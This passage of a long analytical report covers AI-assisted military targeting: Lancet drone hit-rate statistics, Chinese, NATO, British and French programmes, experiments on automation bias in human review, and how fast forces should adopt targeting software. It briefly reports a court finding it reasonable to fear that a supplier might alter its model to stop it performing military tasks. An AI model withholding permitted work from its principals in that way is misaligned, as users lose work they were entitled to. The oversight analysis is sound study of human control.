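| Total | 2,806 | |

LostArmour counts unconfirmed strikes as failures, which lowers its estimated hit rate. A more serious problem is that trackers like LostArmour depend on what Russia publishes, and Russian units have more reason to publish hits than misses. If 500 of 1,000 Lancets hit, and Russia released videos of 70% of the hits and 20% of the misses, about 78% of the videos would show hits.

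- Hits published: 0.70 × 500 = 350
- Misses published: 0.20 × 500 = 100
- Apparent hit rate: 350 / 450 ≈ 78%

A weapon that works half the time would then appear to have almost exactly the claimed hit rate. These publication rates are invented, and nobody outside Russia knows the real ones. Russia does release footage of some failures. Oryx's *Hit or Miss* (2022), a count that ran until March 2023, found 113 hits and 41 misses by Lancets and an older type, as well as six strikes on decoys. Its hit rate of about 73% is close to LostArmour's, but this is weak confirmation because both counts rely on published footage.

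Some of the footage comes from people with a commercial interest in the weapons. In May 2026 ZALA crews released footage of selected strikes using a new AI guidance system, and www1.ru's *"Lancet" with AI destroyed Western equipment* (2026) lists 13 destroyed targets and no misses. Brooks, a former US marine who writes about combat videos, observes that Lancet videos often stop before anyone can judge the damage, and takes this as a sign that the target survived.

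NV's *Ukraine’s intelligence reports major upgrades to Russian Lancet drone* says that operators normally control the Lancet in real time, so most of its hits probably reflect the crew's skill. Even a perfect count of hits would therefore not measure how well its AI performs.

### China: preparing without a war

Chinese strategists expect "informatised" warfare, in which networks give commanders better information, to give way to "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI also helps to interpret that information, choose a response and control the weapons. One military writer, Wang Ronghui, has developed a version called dissipative warfare, which aims to spread disorder through an enemy's military, political and economic systems faster than the enemy can restore order. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) interprets Wang as seeing the time that Western forces spend on human review as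 a weakness to exploit. Wang's articles, published in the newspaper PLA Daily, are not evidence that Chinese forces can fight this way.

China has reorganised its military more than once to suit these ideas. In 2015 it created a Strategic Support Force for space, cyber and electronic warfare. In April 2024 it dissolved that force and set up an Information Support Force to run the military's networks, with separate forces for space and cyberspace. Dissolving the Strategic Support Force after little more than eight years suggests that China's leaders were disappointed with it, although they have not explained what went wrong.

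*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 CSET study by Sam Bresnick, surveyed dozens of Chinese journal articles and found widespread worry among Chinese specialists that the military lacked good data and that commanders could not yet trust AI systems. A military without recent combat has few real examples for training its software and even fewer for testing it.

China can study other countries' wars. 中国军网's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*, an October 2026 article from the PLA Daily, describes Maven as a standing part of US command and a driver of the American military's transformation. It treats the campaign against Iran as proof that Maven works, citing the rapid screening of more than 1,000 targets, and does not mention the school at Minab.

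The same article lists weaknesses that American officials rarely discuss in public. Recognition gets worse under jamming, in cities and against camouflage. Storing secret data in one place makes it vulnerable, and the volume of output can overwhelm commanders. An enemy who believes these weaknesses exist will invest in jammers and decoys.

In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included such an agreement.

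### NATO, Britain and France

In March 2025, NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir for the command that runs its operations. It completed the purchase six months after stating the requirement, which was very fast for the alliance. A shared system makes it easier for European and American headquarters to work together. NATO does not appear to have published an accuracy figure for its version.

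Others in NATO want the alliance to move faster. C2COE, a NATO-accredited command and control centre, argues that land forces must adapt quickly to Russia's digital methods. It cites the 2025 Hedgehog exercise in Estonia as an example of what happens to forces that do not.

Britain's defence review of June 2025 promised to connect the sensors, headquarters and weapons of all the services in a "digital targeting web" by 2027, so the web is still under construction in late 2026. A November 2024 directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, requires project teams to manage an AI system's risks throughout its life and to make named people responsible for them. These rules are more systematic than anything Ukraine has published, but their value depends on whether officials will delay part of the web if it fails a test.

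Ukraine may supply some of the evidence. On 24 August 2026 it signed an agreement with Britain that gives Britain access to Avengers Labs, a Ukrainian collection of battlefield data for training AI. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Britain may also use the data for decision support. The images in the collection show real camouflage, damage and weather, which are hard to reproduce in exercises.

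France has chosen to rely less on American suppliers. In 2024 it created a defence ministry agency, AMIAD, to develop military AI, and in January 2026 the ministry announced an agreement to use models from the French company Mistral. This gives France more control over updates and contract terms, the issues that divided the Pentagon and Anthropic, but it does not make the software more accurate.

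### Does constraint breed lethality?

In an article published by the US Army War College in August 2026, Ruzic argues that sanctions and shortages forced Russia to favour speed, low cost and feedback from combat, and that these choices made its forces more lethal than richer ones that spend years on certification. Western programmes typically take five to ten years, while their adversaries adapt in six to eighteen months. Ruzic sees China as combining Russian speed with Western resources, and treats Ukraine separately as a wartime system that no country could copy in peacetime.

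Some evidence supports the argument. Glaz/Groza spread through the Russian army within about two years, and Bondar describes how the state mass-produced a cheap drone, the Molniya, once it had worked in combat. But Russia tried both systems before expanding their use, so they are also examples of testing before wide adoption.

The Lancet is Ruzic's main case, and the evidence is weaker than the article suggests. It attributes the 77.7% to Russia and cites Army Recognition's *Russia Launches Over 2800 Lancet Drones Targeting Ukrainian Artillery*, which repeats the LostArmour count from Russian media. Ruzic also wants the Pentagon to judge weapons by cost per effect, and gives an example in which a $30 million Reaper drone destroys 100 targets, at $300,000 each, while a $30,000 loitering munition destroys one. The second figure assumes that every munition destroys its target. With LostArmour's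 own numbers, the cost is

$30,000 / 0.26 ≈ $115,000 per target destroyed

The Reaper then costs less than three times as much as the munition, not ten times. Neither figure includes crews, and the Reaper's also omits its missiles, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. A more basic weakness of cost per effect is that a strike on a civilian lorry counts as a cheap success unless someone checks what each target was.

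Other developers short of resources have failed or slowed down. Kronshtadt, a Russian drone company hampered by sanctions and dependent on state contracts, promised AI-controlled swarms from 2021. Bondar found no evidence that it ever fielded one, and by August 2025 industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy. The Institute for the Study of War reports that shortages of money, computing power and AI specialists slowed Ukraine's work on AI drones. Both countries turned to drones guided by fibre-optic cable, which resist jamming without AI. That was a sensible response to scarcity, but it is not evidence that scarcity speeds up AI adoption.

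Russia's progress also depends on other countries' resources. More than half of the AI-related components that investigators recovered from its drones came from American companies. Ukraine's use of the Hornet, which an American company makes with its own targeting software, is one of the largest reported uses of AI guidance in the war. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of their strikes used AI guidance.

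Ruzic could reply that the Hornet still improved through combat, and the article does distinguish useful constraints from a mere lack of resources. But it compares Russia at war with Western forces that are mostly at peace, so the pressure of war may explain what it attributes to constraint. The Chinese case cannot separate the effects of war and constraint, because China is neither poor nor at war, and Ruzic acknowledges inferring its methods from outside signs. The American campaign against Iran is a better test, because a rich force at war used AI targeting on a very large scale. This suggests that rapid adoption does not require scarcity.

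Kuo's theory predicts that overstretched forces will gamble badly, which is nearly the opposite of what Ruzic's predicts. To choose between the theories, researchers would need to include constrained forces whose innovations failed, compare them with richer forces under similar pressure, and count every launch, including those nobody filmed.

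## Can human approval make up for an unreliable system?

American commanders answer worries about AI targeting by pointing to the person who approves each strike. DefenseScoop reported Admiral Cooper saying in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". CENTCOM spokesman Hawkins makes the same point in a Jewish World Review article, adding that commanders select targets through a rigorous legal process. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* quotes a distinction between AI that supports the steps leading to a strike and AI that controls them.

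Put precisely, the argument is that the software only recommends and a person decides, so the person will catch the software's mistakes before anyone fires. The first two claims can be true and the conclusion still false, because it depends on how well people check. To catch a mistake, a reviewer needs:

- time to examine the target
- information that does not come from the system under review
- the skill to interpret that information
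- authority to refuse without damaging a career
- knowledge of when the system tends to fail

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026) has a similar list and treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and screen design second. An armed force that adopts a system before measuring its errors cannot give its reviewers the last item.

### Do people follow bad advice?

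Reviewers can show automation bias or its opposite, algorithm aversion, which leads them to reject a machine's good advice.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used advice when identifying aircraft. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, labeled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

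People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. People who were better at the task also switched less often after AI advice, about 18% of the time if they got every practice round right and more than 25% if they got none right.

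In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The results below come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
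| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, share of trials with wrong advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow the AI into a mistake, even after the researchers allowed for differences in practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. This is encouraging, but the 8.3% leaves out cases where cadets had already chosen the wrong answer and the advice confirmed it, so they did not catch all of the other 92% of errors.

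The last row probably exaggerates distrust. Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if the participant switched answers. They say they analysed only cases where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Random advice would do that about half the time, but they analysed 516 cadet trials, close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). Many of the "rejections" may therefore be rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who had no reason to switch.

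For unproven systems, the more important result is that cadets responded to claims about testing. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The public barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as good calibration, but that depends on the label being true. In the experiment, the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, so an army that overstates its testing could mislead its best-trained reviewers most.

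The comparison has other limits. The two surveys took place three years apart, cadets are not serving officers, and the experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine raised no alert.

People did much worse when they could not check the AI's advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed civilian participants a rapid series of images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which mark it had carried. A robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, and participants decided whether to fire a missile.

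In the first experiment, 135 people reversed 58.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second, 423 people reversed 67.3%, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot had told participants that it could be wrong. The samples and tasks differ too much from those in the West Point study for a direct comparison. The most obvious difference is that the cadets could look at the aircraft again.

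### When soldiers trust the machine too little

The most realistic experiment found the opposite problem, a reluctance to rely on the system. *Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. They showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened many civilians, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Explaining the system's recommendations reduced this aversion.

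This finding seems to conflict with the reported 20-second reviews of Lavender's suggestions, but both can be accurate because people in an experiment have no quota to meet and no standing permission to rely on a list. Kahn and colleagues make the related point that if an organisation's procedures instruct staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation rather than from individual bias.

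Senior American officers also describe their trust in AI as conditional. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. A Modern War Institute article on what appears to be the same survey reports nearly 100 responses. Officers rated their trust in imaginary AI systems, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The highest level of precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with a moderate level. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with shared control, and the highest civilian toll lowered it by 0.31. These are stated attitudes, and officers who value precision still need someone to tell them how precise a system is.

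Distrusting a correct system can also be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes*, whose crew rejected correct data from the ship's Aegis system, though they overstate the case by saying that Aegis had identified the aircraft as an airliner. In a targeting cell, a reviewer who dismisses a correct warning that a building is a school does as much harm as one who accepts a false report that it is a barracks.

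### Minutes and mistakes

None of these experiments lasted as long as a war. The following figures are illustrative. They assume that 20 reviewers are on duty at all times, which gives 480 person-hours a day, that one person reviews each target, and that reviewers spend their entire shifts reviewing targets.

| Workload | Time for each target |
|---|---|
| 1,000 targets a day | 28.8 minutes |
| 5,000 targets a day | 5.8 minutes |
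| 1,000 decisions an hour | 72 seconds |

A reviewer with 28.8 minutes could open a recent image, read the source reports and telephone another office, but one with 72 seconds could read little more than the system's summary. The table's figures don't apply to the first day in Iran, because staff had prepared many of those targets months earlier.

Suppose the software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. If reviewers approve all the valid targets and catch 80% of the mistakes, 20 wrong targets get through, which is about 2% of strikes. If they catch only 20% of the mistakes, 80 get through, or about 8% of strikes.

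Many more mistakes get through when reviewers have more nominations to check and less time for each. At the same 10% error rate, 500 of 5,000 nominations are wrong, and hurried reviewers who catch only 20% of those miss 400. That is twenty times the 20 mistakes that careful reviewers, catching 80%, missed in 1,000 nominations. The 80% and 20% catch rates are assumptions, because nobody has published the real rate for Maven's users.

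A second reviewer who also catches 80% of mistakes could cut the remaining 20 to about 4, but only if they look at different evidence from the first reviewer.

Better software reduces the number of mistakes that reach reviewers, but it may also make reviewers less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has approved 300 sound targets in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be a school. Better software is still likely to be safer overall, but by less than its lower error rate suggests.

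### Choices made before the reviewer looks

A reviewer can reject a bad target only if it appears on the screen with enough information to raise doubt. Software that filters and ranks intelligence affects both. It may discard a photograph as irrelevant, merge two reports into one sentence, or put a target so far down the list that nobody reaches it.

War on the Rocks distinguishes filtering from ordinary automation bias, in which a commander can see several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the recommended one. When a system filters out the alternatives, the commander may never learn that they existed. The aircraft experiments could not detect this problem because participants always saw the aircraft and judged it before receiving advice.

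Some filtering is unavoidable because no staff could look at everything that satellites and drones collect. Human analysts also leave things out of their summaries, but a commander can ask them what they omitted. A flaw in a program's filter may affect every list it produces without anyone noticing.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that American policy overlooks this influence because it assumes that decision support preserves human judgement. They want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to software that recommends targets. A rule about who may change a ranking threshold would be a useful addition, since that person decides what hundreds of reviewers will see.

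### Responsibility, delegation and skill

American doctrine holds commanders responsible for their strikes, but that does not ensure that they understood what they approved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a test that requires a system to respond to a person's reasons and its behaviour to be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it. A commander who signs a list of 1,000 targets may meet the legal requirement for a responsible person but fail the test's traceability requirement.

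Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose naming one accountable individual in the chain of command for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets. This would prevent people from blaming the machine or one another, but it could be unfair if the named person had only a minute to find a fault hidden in a database. An inquiry should also be able to investigate whoever set the pace of approvals or fielded the software without a known error rate, because their decisions mattered more.

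*Don't blame me*, a February 2026 study of human oversight, identifies a related dilemma with software that greys out options it classifies as unsafe. This can prevent mistakes, but an overseer left with only one option is hardly choosing. The loss of choice may be worth it if the software is accurate, but if nobody knows how accurate it is, the overseer loses the power to correct it and has no assurance of greater safety.

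Large target lists also push approval down the ranks. A general who spent two minutes on each of 1,000 targets would need more than 33 hours, so the general must either approve them in batches or let junior officers decide. A captain with ten targets can study each one and may know the area better, but has less experience and more to lose by holding up an operation. Delegation therefore works only if junior officers have the authority to reject targets as well as approve them. More broadly, according to War on the Rocks, doctrine and command climate determine whether staff see exercising judgement as part of their job or as something that slows it down.

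Advice can influence even how people weigh soldiers' lives against civilians'. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose how to divide losses between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. The share was almost the same for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The study had no group that answered again without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds on their own. The result still suggests that young officers need to hear the competing considerations together rather than one recommendation at a time.

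Analysts may also lose the skill to judge targets over time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, from October 2025, lists loss of skill and reduced awareness of the situation among the known side effects of automation that leaves the final decision to a person. An analyst who has only approved finished target folders may not recognize a weak one. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, the people who were worst at the task relied on the AI most. If approving targets erodes the skill of identifying them, reviewers may depend on the software more each year, whether or not it improves. No published study has measured this loss of skill in a targeting cell, but a force could do so by periodically having analysts build folders by hand and scoring the results.

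### Remedies in the review process

The most valuable change would be to give each reviewer at least one recent source that the software did not use. Some designers also want reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This is sensible but not enough. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study did this and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed, and they had nothing to check the robot against. Explanations from the software can't replace separate evidence either. The Israeli experiment found that explanations made people more willing to use the advice, which is good only when the advice is right.

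A headquarters can mix known errors into the review queue and count how many its staff catch, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. This would replace the invented 80% and 20% with a measurement. If reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted errors, the true rate would probably lie between 67% and 89%. Planted errors also keep people alert when real errors are rare. They must resemble the system's real mistakes, or the test will overstate how many of those mistakes reviewers catch. A technical lock must prevent a planted target from ever reaching a weapon, and exercises are the safest place to start.

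A military could require reviewers to write down why they approved a target. This takes little effort and creates a record for investigators, but under time pressure people will paste the same sentence into every target folder or ask a chatbot to write it. It is harder to fake an answer to a narrower question, such as when the newest image was taken and what it shows next to the target. The rule should cover approvals as well as refusals, because approving becomes the easier choice if only refusals need a reason.

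**Limits on rate.** A minimum of 30 minutes per target would hold the 20 reviewers to 960 targets a day. This would leave time for the other remedies, but the delay could be dangerous when the enemy is about to fire. A force could exempt missile launchers and other fleeting targets while keeping the limit for buildings, which can usually wait half an hour. Commanders will want to lift the limit when they are under the most pressure, so someone outside the targeting cell should have to agree and record the decision. Such a limit would not work for a weapon like Patriot, whose crews may have only seconds to decide.

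A careful human check would take up some of the time that the software saves. If the software cuts target preparation from several hours to a few minutes, a half-hour check still leaves most of the gain. But the Pentagon does not reliably require even the basic conditions for review. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examines a hypothetical targeting programme. It finds that the department's software-buying process has no fixed step to verify that meaningful human oversight is technically possible before the programme moves from planning to execution.

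## Is it better to adopt early or to wait?

Human review catches only some of a system's mistakes, so a force that doesn't know its software's error rate still has to decide how far to rely on it. A headquarters must decide when to start using the software and, separately, when to give up the people and methods it might replace, though the two decisions are usually presented as a single choice between speed and caution. The best arguments for speed apply to the first decision, and the best arguments for caution apply to the second.

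### The case for speed

The most common argument for adopting early is that rivals will not wait. In his January memo, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Hegseth calls military AI a race in which "speed wins". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) offers a historical parallel in which Britain fielded the first tanks, but Germany soon pulled ahead by adopting them systematically. The parallel supports good organisation more than haste, because Germany formed its first panzer divisions 19 years after British tanks first went into battle.

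*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) makes a more detailed case that adoption is still too slow. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, wrote the August study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It lists eight barriers: technical limits, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. The Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test. The Replicator programme promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years but had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline.

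A major war would quickly remove the political obstacles, but Steckler argues that it might then be too late to redesign doctrine, units and training. Ukraine, for example, received its first F-16 fighters 15 months after the United States agreed to the transfer, and its pilots needed several more months to fly them consistently. Steckler's study is mainly about drones, which factories have to build in huge numbers. It is weaker evidence that the military is adopting headquarters software late, since Maven has already reached every American combatant command.

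Some faults also appear only in use. The Switchblade, a small attack drone that made up most of Replicator's deliveries, performed poorly under heavy jamming in Ukraine because its early tests had not prepared it for that. Crews need practice as well. In 2024, during fighting with Yemen's Houthis, an American warship captain postponed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler blames a lack of doctrine and training. The captain's caution was sensible, but a force that never practises with a system will face the same uncertainty whenever it fights.

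Finally, the existing process makes mistakes too. The human analysts in the 2024 Maven tests were wrong 16% of the time, and a false entry that people had left in a database led to the strike on the school in Minab. If software would reduce mistakes, every month of delay has a cost:

extra mistakes from waiting = (old error rate − new error rate) × number of targets

If the old process misidentifies 3% of targets and the new one would misidentify 2%, keeping the old process for another 5,000 targets causes 50 extra mistakes. If the rates are reversed, adopting early causes the 50 extra mistakes. Nobody can tell which is true without measuring both error rates.

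### Are rivals really ahead?

The argument for adopting early to keep up with rivals assumes that those rivals are moving fast and that their systems work. If the software is faulty, a rival that reorganises around it has mostly harmed itself.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) rejects comparisons with the nuclear arms race because a nuclear test showed everyone what the weapon could do, whereas AI's military reputation has relied on promises and perception. The campaign against Iran has since shown that AI can speed up targeting, but its reputation for accuracy still relies on promises and perception. The PLA Daily mistook Maven's speed for proof that it works, and American officials could make the same mistake about Chinese announcements.

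*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes how a state that demonstrates a new capability puts pressure on its rivals to match it. If both sides think AI favours the attacker, each may fear that waiting gives the other an advantage, which creates a reason to strike first. Waiting to adopt AI may also be dangerous, because a rival's system may turn out to work. A government should therefore spend money on finding out how well its rivals' systems perform before it matches their pace.

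### How early choices harden

Steckler's own best example shows how hard it can be to stop. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force paired Apache attack helicopters with drones, and its brigade commander said missions succeeded up to 95% of the time, compared with 80% for either aircraft alone. From 2014 the Army put Apaches and an older drone, the Shadow, under one command, partly to replace scout helicopters it was giving up. The Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in some weather that Apaches could handle. Some units deployed without their Shadows.

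An early success with a different and better combination of equipment had led the Army to commit to this pairing, which it kept until 2025 at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for the squadron's commitment to the idea. It was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing that it would end the programme. Steckler blames a culture that promotes people who report success, and the lack of any channel for junior leaders to report failure.

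Ukrainian units seem to manage this better. Ukraine has cut the time it takes to test and approve an unmanned system from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and a soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That works for a cheap drone that crashes in front of its crew, but much less well for targeting software, whose mistakes look like successful strikes until someone investigates. Kreps (2025) points out in *AI on the Frontline* that commanders without reliable records cannot diagnose mistakes or improve their tactics. A force may therefore learn very little about such a system's accuracy from using it in war for a year.

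### Dependence on one supplier

In 2026 the Pentagon found it hard to remove software that its staff relied on. On 27 February Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's models. Reuters' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in March that some users were deliberately slow to comply and others had gone back to searching data by hand in Excel. A contractor's chief executive said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

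The change was quicker than that but still missed the deadline. The Pentagon confirmed in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, had said in September that Maven made the switch months earlier. But according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the BBC that Claude had been hard to remove quickly because it was deeply integrated with Maven.

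According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Michael called relying on a single model a mistake and wants to use several. He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude. User preference does not measure accuracy, and the Pentagon has published no comparison of the models' error rates in Maven. *The Pentagon is rewriting how it buys AI* (Federal News Network, 2026) describes using several suppliers as a safeguard that makes integration harder.

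Adding more language models does not reduce the Pentagon's dependence on Palantir. Toh and Mullins (2026) note in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Palantir owns the Maven platform and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers funded its development. The ceiling on the main contract rose from $480 million in 2024 to $1.3 billion in 2025, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* reports that the Pentagon has asked for more than $1.5 billion for fiscal year 2027 to give more staff access to Maven, as part of a plan for "AI-enabled" headquarters. If a headquarters is designed around one company's product, replacing that product will be much harder than replacing a language model inside it.

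Suppliers can also change their products. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority found it reasonable to fear that the company might alter Claude to stop it performing military tasks, according to the Associated Press's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The same reasoning applies to any supplier that controls updates.

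Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop, maintain and oversee AI, starting with data. The military could start cheaply by owning its labelled test images and its records of the AI's past recommendations. It could then test a competing supplier's product before it needed one.

### Units that do not wait

Even if a force decides to wait, its units may already be using commercial tools without formal approval, which Kreps calls "shadow" adoption. American soldiers did this in the 1990s with civilian GPS receivers, which were useful but came without the usual training and maintenance. Ukrainian soldiers coordinated through the messaging app Telegram until the government banned it from official devices in September 2024 for fear that Russia could exploit it.

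Pressure to use AI, combined with weak official tools, pushes people towards unofficial ones. One American official told Vincent that a personal Claude subscription at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, though the official did not say that any of this was government work. Another official refuses to look at any staff product that has not been through AI at least once.

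Kreps proposes approved tools for common tasks, along with reports of any unofficial use so that commanders at least know about it. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil is one such tool, although the first official complained that it could not run agents or work inside an email inbox. A ban without a good alternative would probably lead people to hide their AI use from those who need to check it.

### Four ways to adopt

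Between refusing a system and depending on it, a force has several options.

| Way of adopting | What the force learns | Cost | Going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial beside the old process | How often each is wrong on the same targets | Two teams' wages, and a delay before any savings | Easy, because the old process never stopped |
| Lower-risk tasks only | How the software handles real data and users, but little about identifying targets | Low, with small benefits | Easy while staff can still do the tasks by hand |
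| Authority that widens with evidence | Error rates for each type of target and setting | Constant testing, and rules that keep changing | Fairly easy, because commanders can withdraw one permission at a time |
| Full replacement | Speed and workload, with nothing to compare accuracy against | Cheapest at first and most expensive if it fails | Slow, because the force must recruit and train again |

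Lower-risk tasks are a good place to start, but the risk is easy to misjudge. Formatting an intelligence report, for example, seems harmless but probably helped hide the chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship.

Militaries need a rule for when to widen authority, and Kreps suggests using the software's stated confidence. A high-confidence identification could authorise immediate action, a medium one would need human review, and a low one would require more intelligence. This is only safe if the stated confidence is accurate. Suppose the software marks 1,000 objects as 95% certain. If that figure is accurate, 50 are wrong. If new camouflage cuts the true accuracy to 80% while the screen still shows 95%, 200 are wrong, and nobody reviews any of them. High-confidence results therefore need regular random checks. The threshold also has to stay fixed under pressure, which Lavender's did not.

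Gallitelli, an Italian army major, proposes matching human control to the situation in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025). People would make every critical decision in confusing places such as cities, but software could act under supervision in missile defence, where seconds matter. The software would hand decisions back to people when its uncertainty passed a set limit. *Superintelligence Strategy* similarly puts more weight on human approval for severe or escalatory attacks than for small engagements. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* warns that errors accumulate when software handles several stages of targeting in a row, which is a reason to widen its authority one stage at a time.

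Few of these safeguards are in regular use, as far as public information shows.

| Safeguard | Proposed by | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Compare software and people on the same cases | Kane and Chaudhry, Gallitelli | American trials, but apparently not for every update |
| Let confidence decide who may act | Kreps, Gallitelli | NATO members apply different thresholds, according to Kreps |
| Record the model version and evidence behind each recommendation | Kreps | Apparently not in the American strikes on Iraq in 2024 |
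| Give several units identical inputs and compare their responses | Kreps | None known for targeting software |
| Employ teams to deceive the system | Steckler, Gallitelli | No published results for Maven |
| Let troops report failures anonymously | Steckler | None known, though Ukrainian units can review equipment they buy |

### A headquarters with 40 posts to cut

A hypothetical headquarters has 60 targeting staff, and a supplier says that 20 could do the same work with new software. The commander can cut 40 posts now or keep them for a year while two teams work side by side.

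At $150,000 a person, keeping the 40 for a year costs $6 million. If the headquarters cuts them and the software fails, recruiting and training replacements costs $30 million and takes two years. If q is the chance that the software fails, the year of parallel running pays for itself when

30q > 6, which means q > 20%

That calculation leaves out the mistaken strikes a failing system would cause and the danger of going two years without enough trained people. With these included, the trial would be justified even if the system were much less likely to fail.

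Besides saving money, a serious argument for cutting staff now is that large staffs are slow and vulnerable. Gallitelli cites the strategist Benjamin Jensen, who argues that Russia found this out when Ukraine repeatedly struck its command posts. But instead of cutting the 40 people, the headquarters could move them to a rear base and still call on their skills.

In the trial, both teams assess the same 3,000 candidate targets over the year, drawn from exercises, past operations and current work. Each team records its answer before seeing the other's. At first, the commander acts only on the old team's answers in current operations. Suppose the teams disagree on 240 candidates, and outside investigators find that the old team was right on 140 and the software team on 100. If the teams were equally good, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 30, so a gap of 40 is fairly good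 evidence that the software team is worse.

The investigators must also check a random sample of the 2,760 candidates on which the teams agreed, because both teams may have relied on the same outdated database. As with CENTCOM, 299 checks would be enough if the investigators found no mistakes.

The headquarters can use the software from the first day for tasks such as copying data between systems and flagging old images. If results are good after six months, it can let the software team handle military vehicles in open country, and later buildings far from civilians. Each extension needs good results for that kind of target, and the software should go back to the trial after any major update. The headquarters should cut staff posts last, after the software has passed in every setting where it expects to fight.

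The commander should write down the results that will stop the expansion before the trial begins, when nobody yet has a result to defend:

- The software team makes more mistakes than the old team on any type of target, by more than chance would explain.
- It approves a school, hospital or other protected site that the old team rejected.
- Fewer than 90% of the identifications it marks as 95% certain prove correct.
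- Its reviewers miss more than a fifth of the errors that testers plant.
- Investigators cannot reconstruct from the records why it recommended a target.

Approving a single hospital as a target should pause the expansion, even if the overall error rate is low, because one such mistake may reveal a fault that will recur.

Even if the trial succeeds, the headquarters should keep practicing some older skills. Its staff must be able to build a target folder from original sources, interpret unlabeled imagery, check a site against recent evidence and the no-strike list, and estimate civilian harm by hand. They must also be able to run an urgent strike by voice and map when the network fails. Working without the software one day a month would show whether they still can. Britain kept its Observer Corps after it built radar, and the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015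 because an enemy might disrupt GPS. Hegseth's review of funding for exercises without AI is an obstacle for American headquarters.

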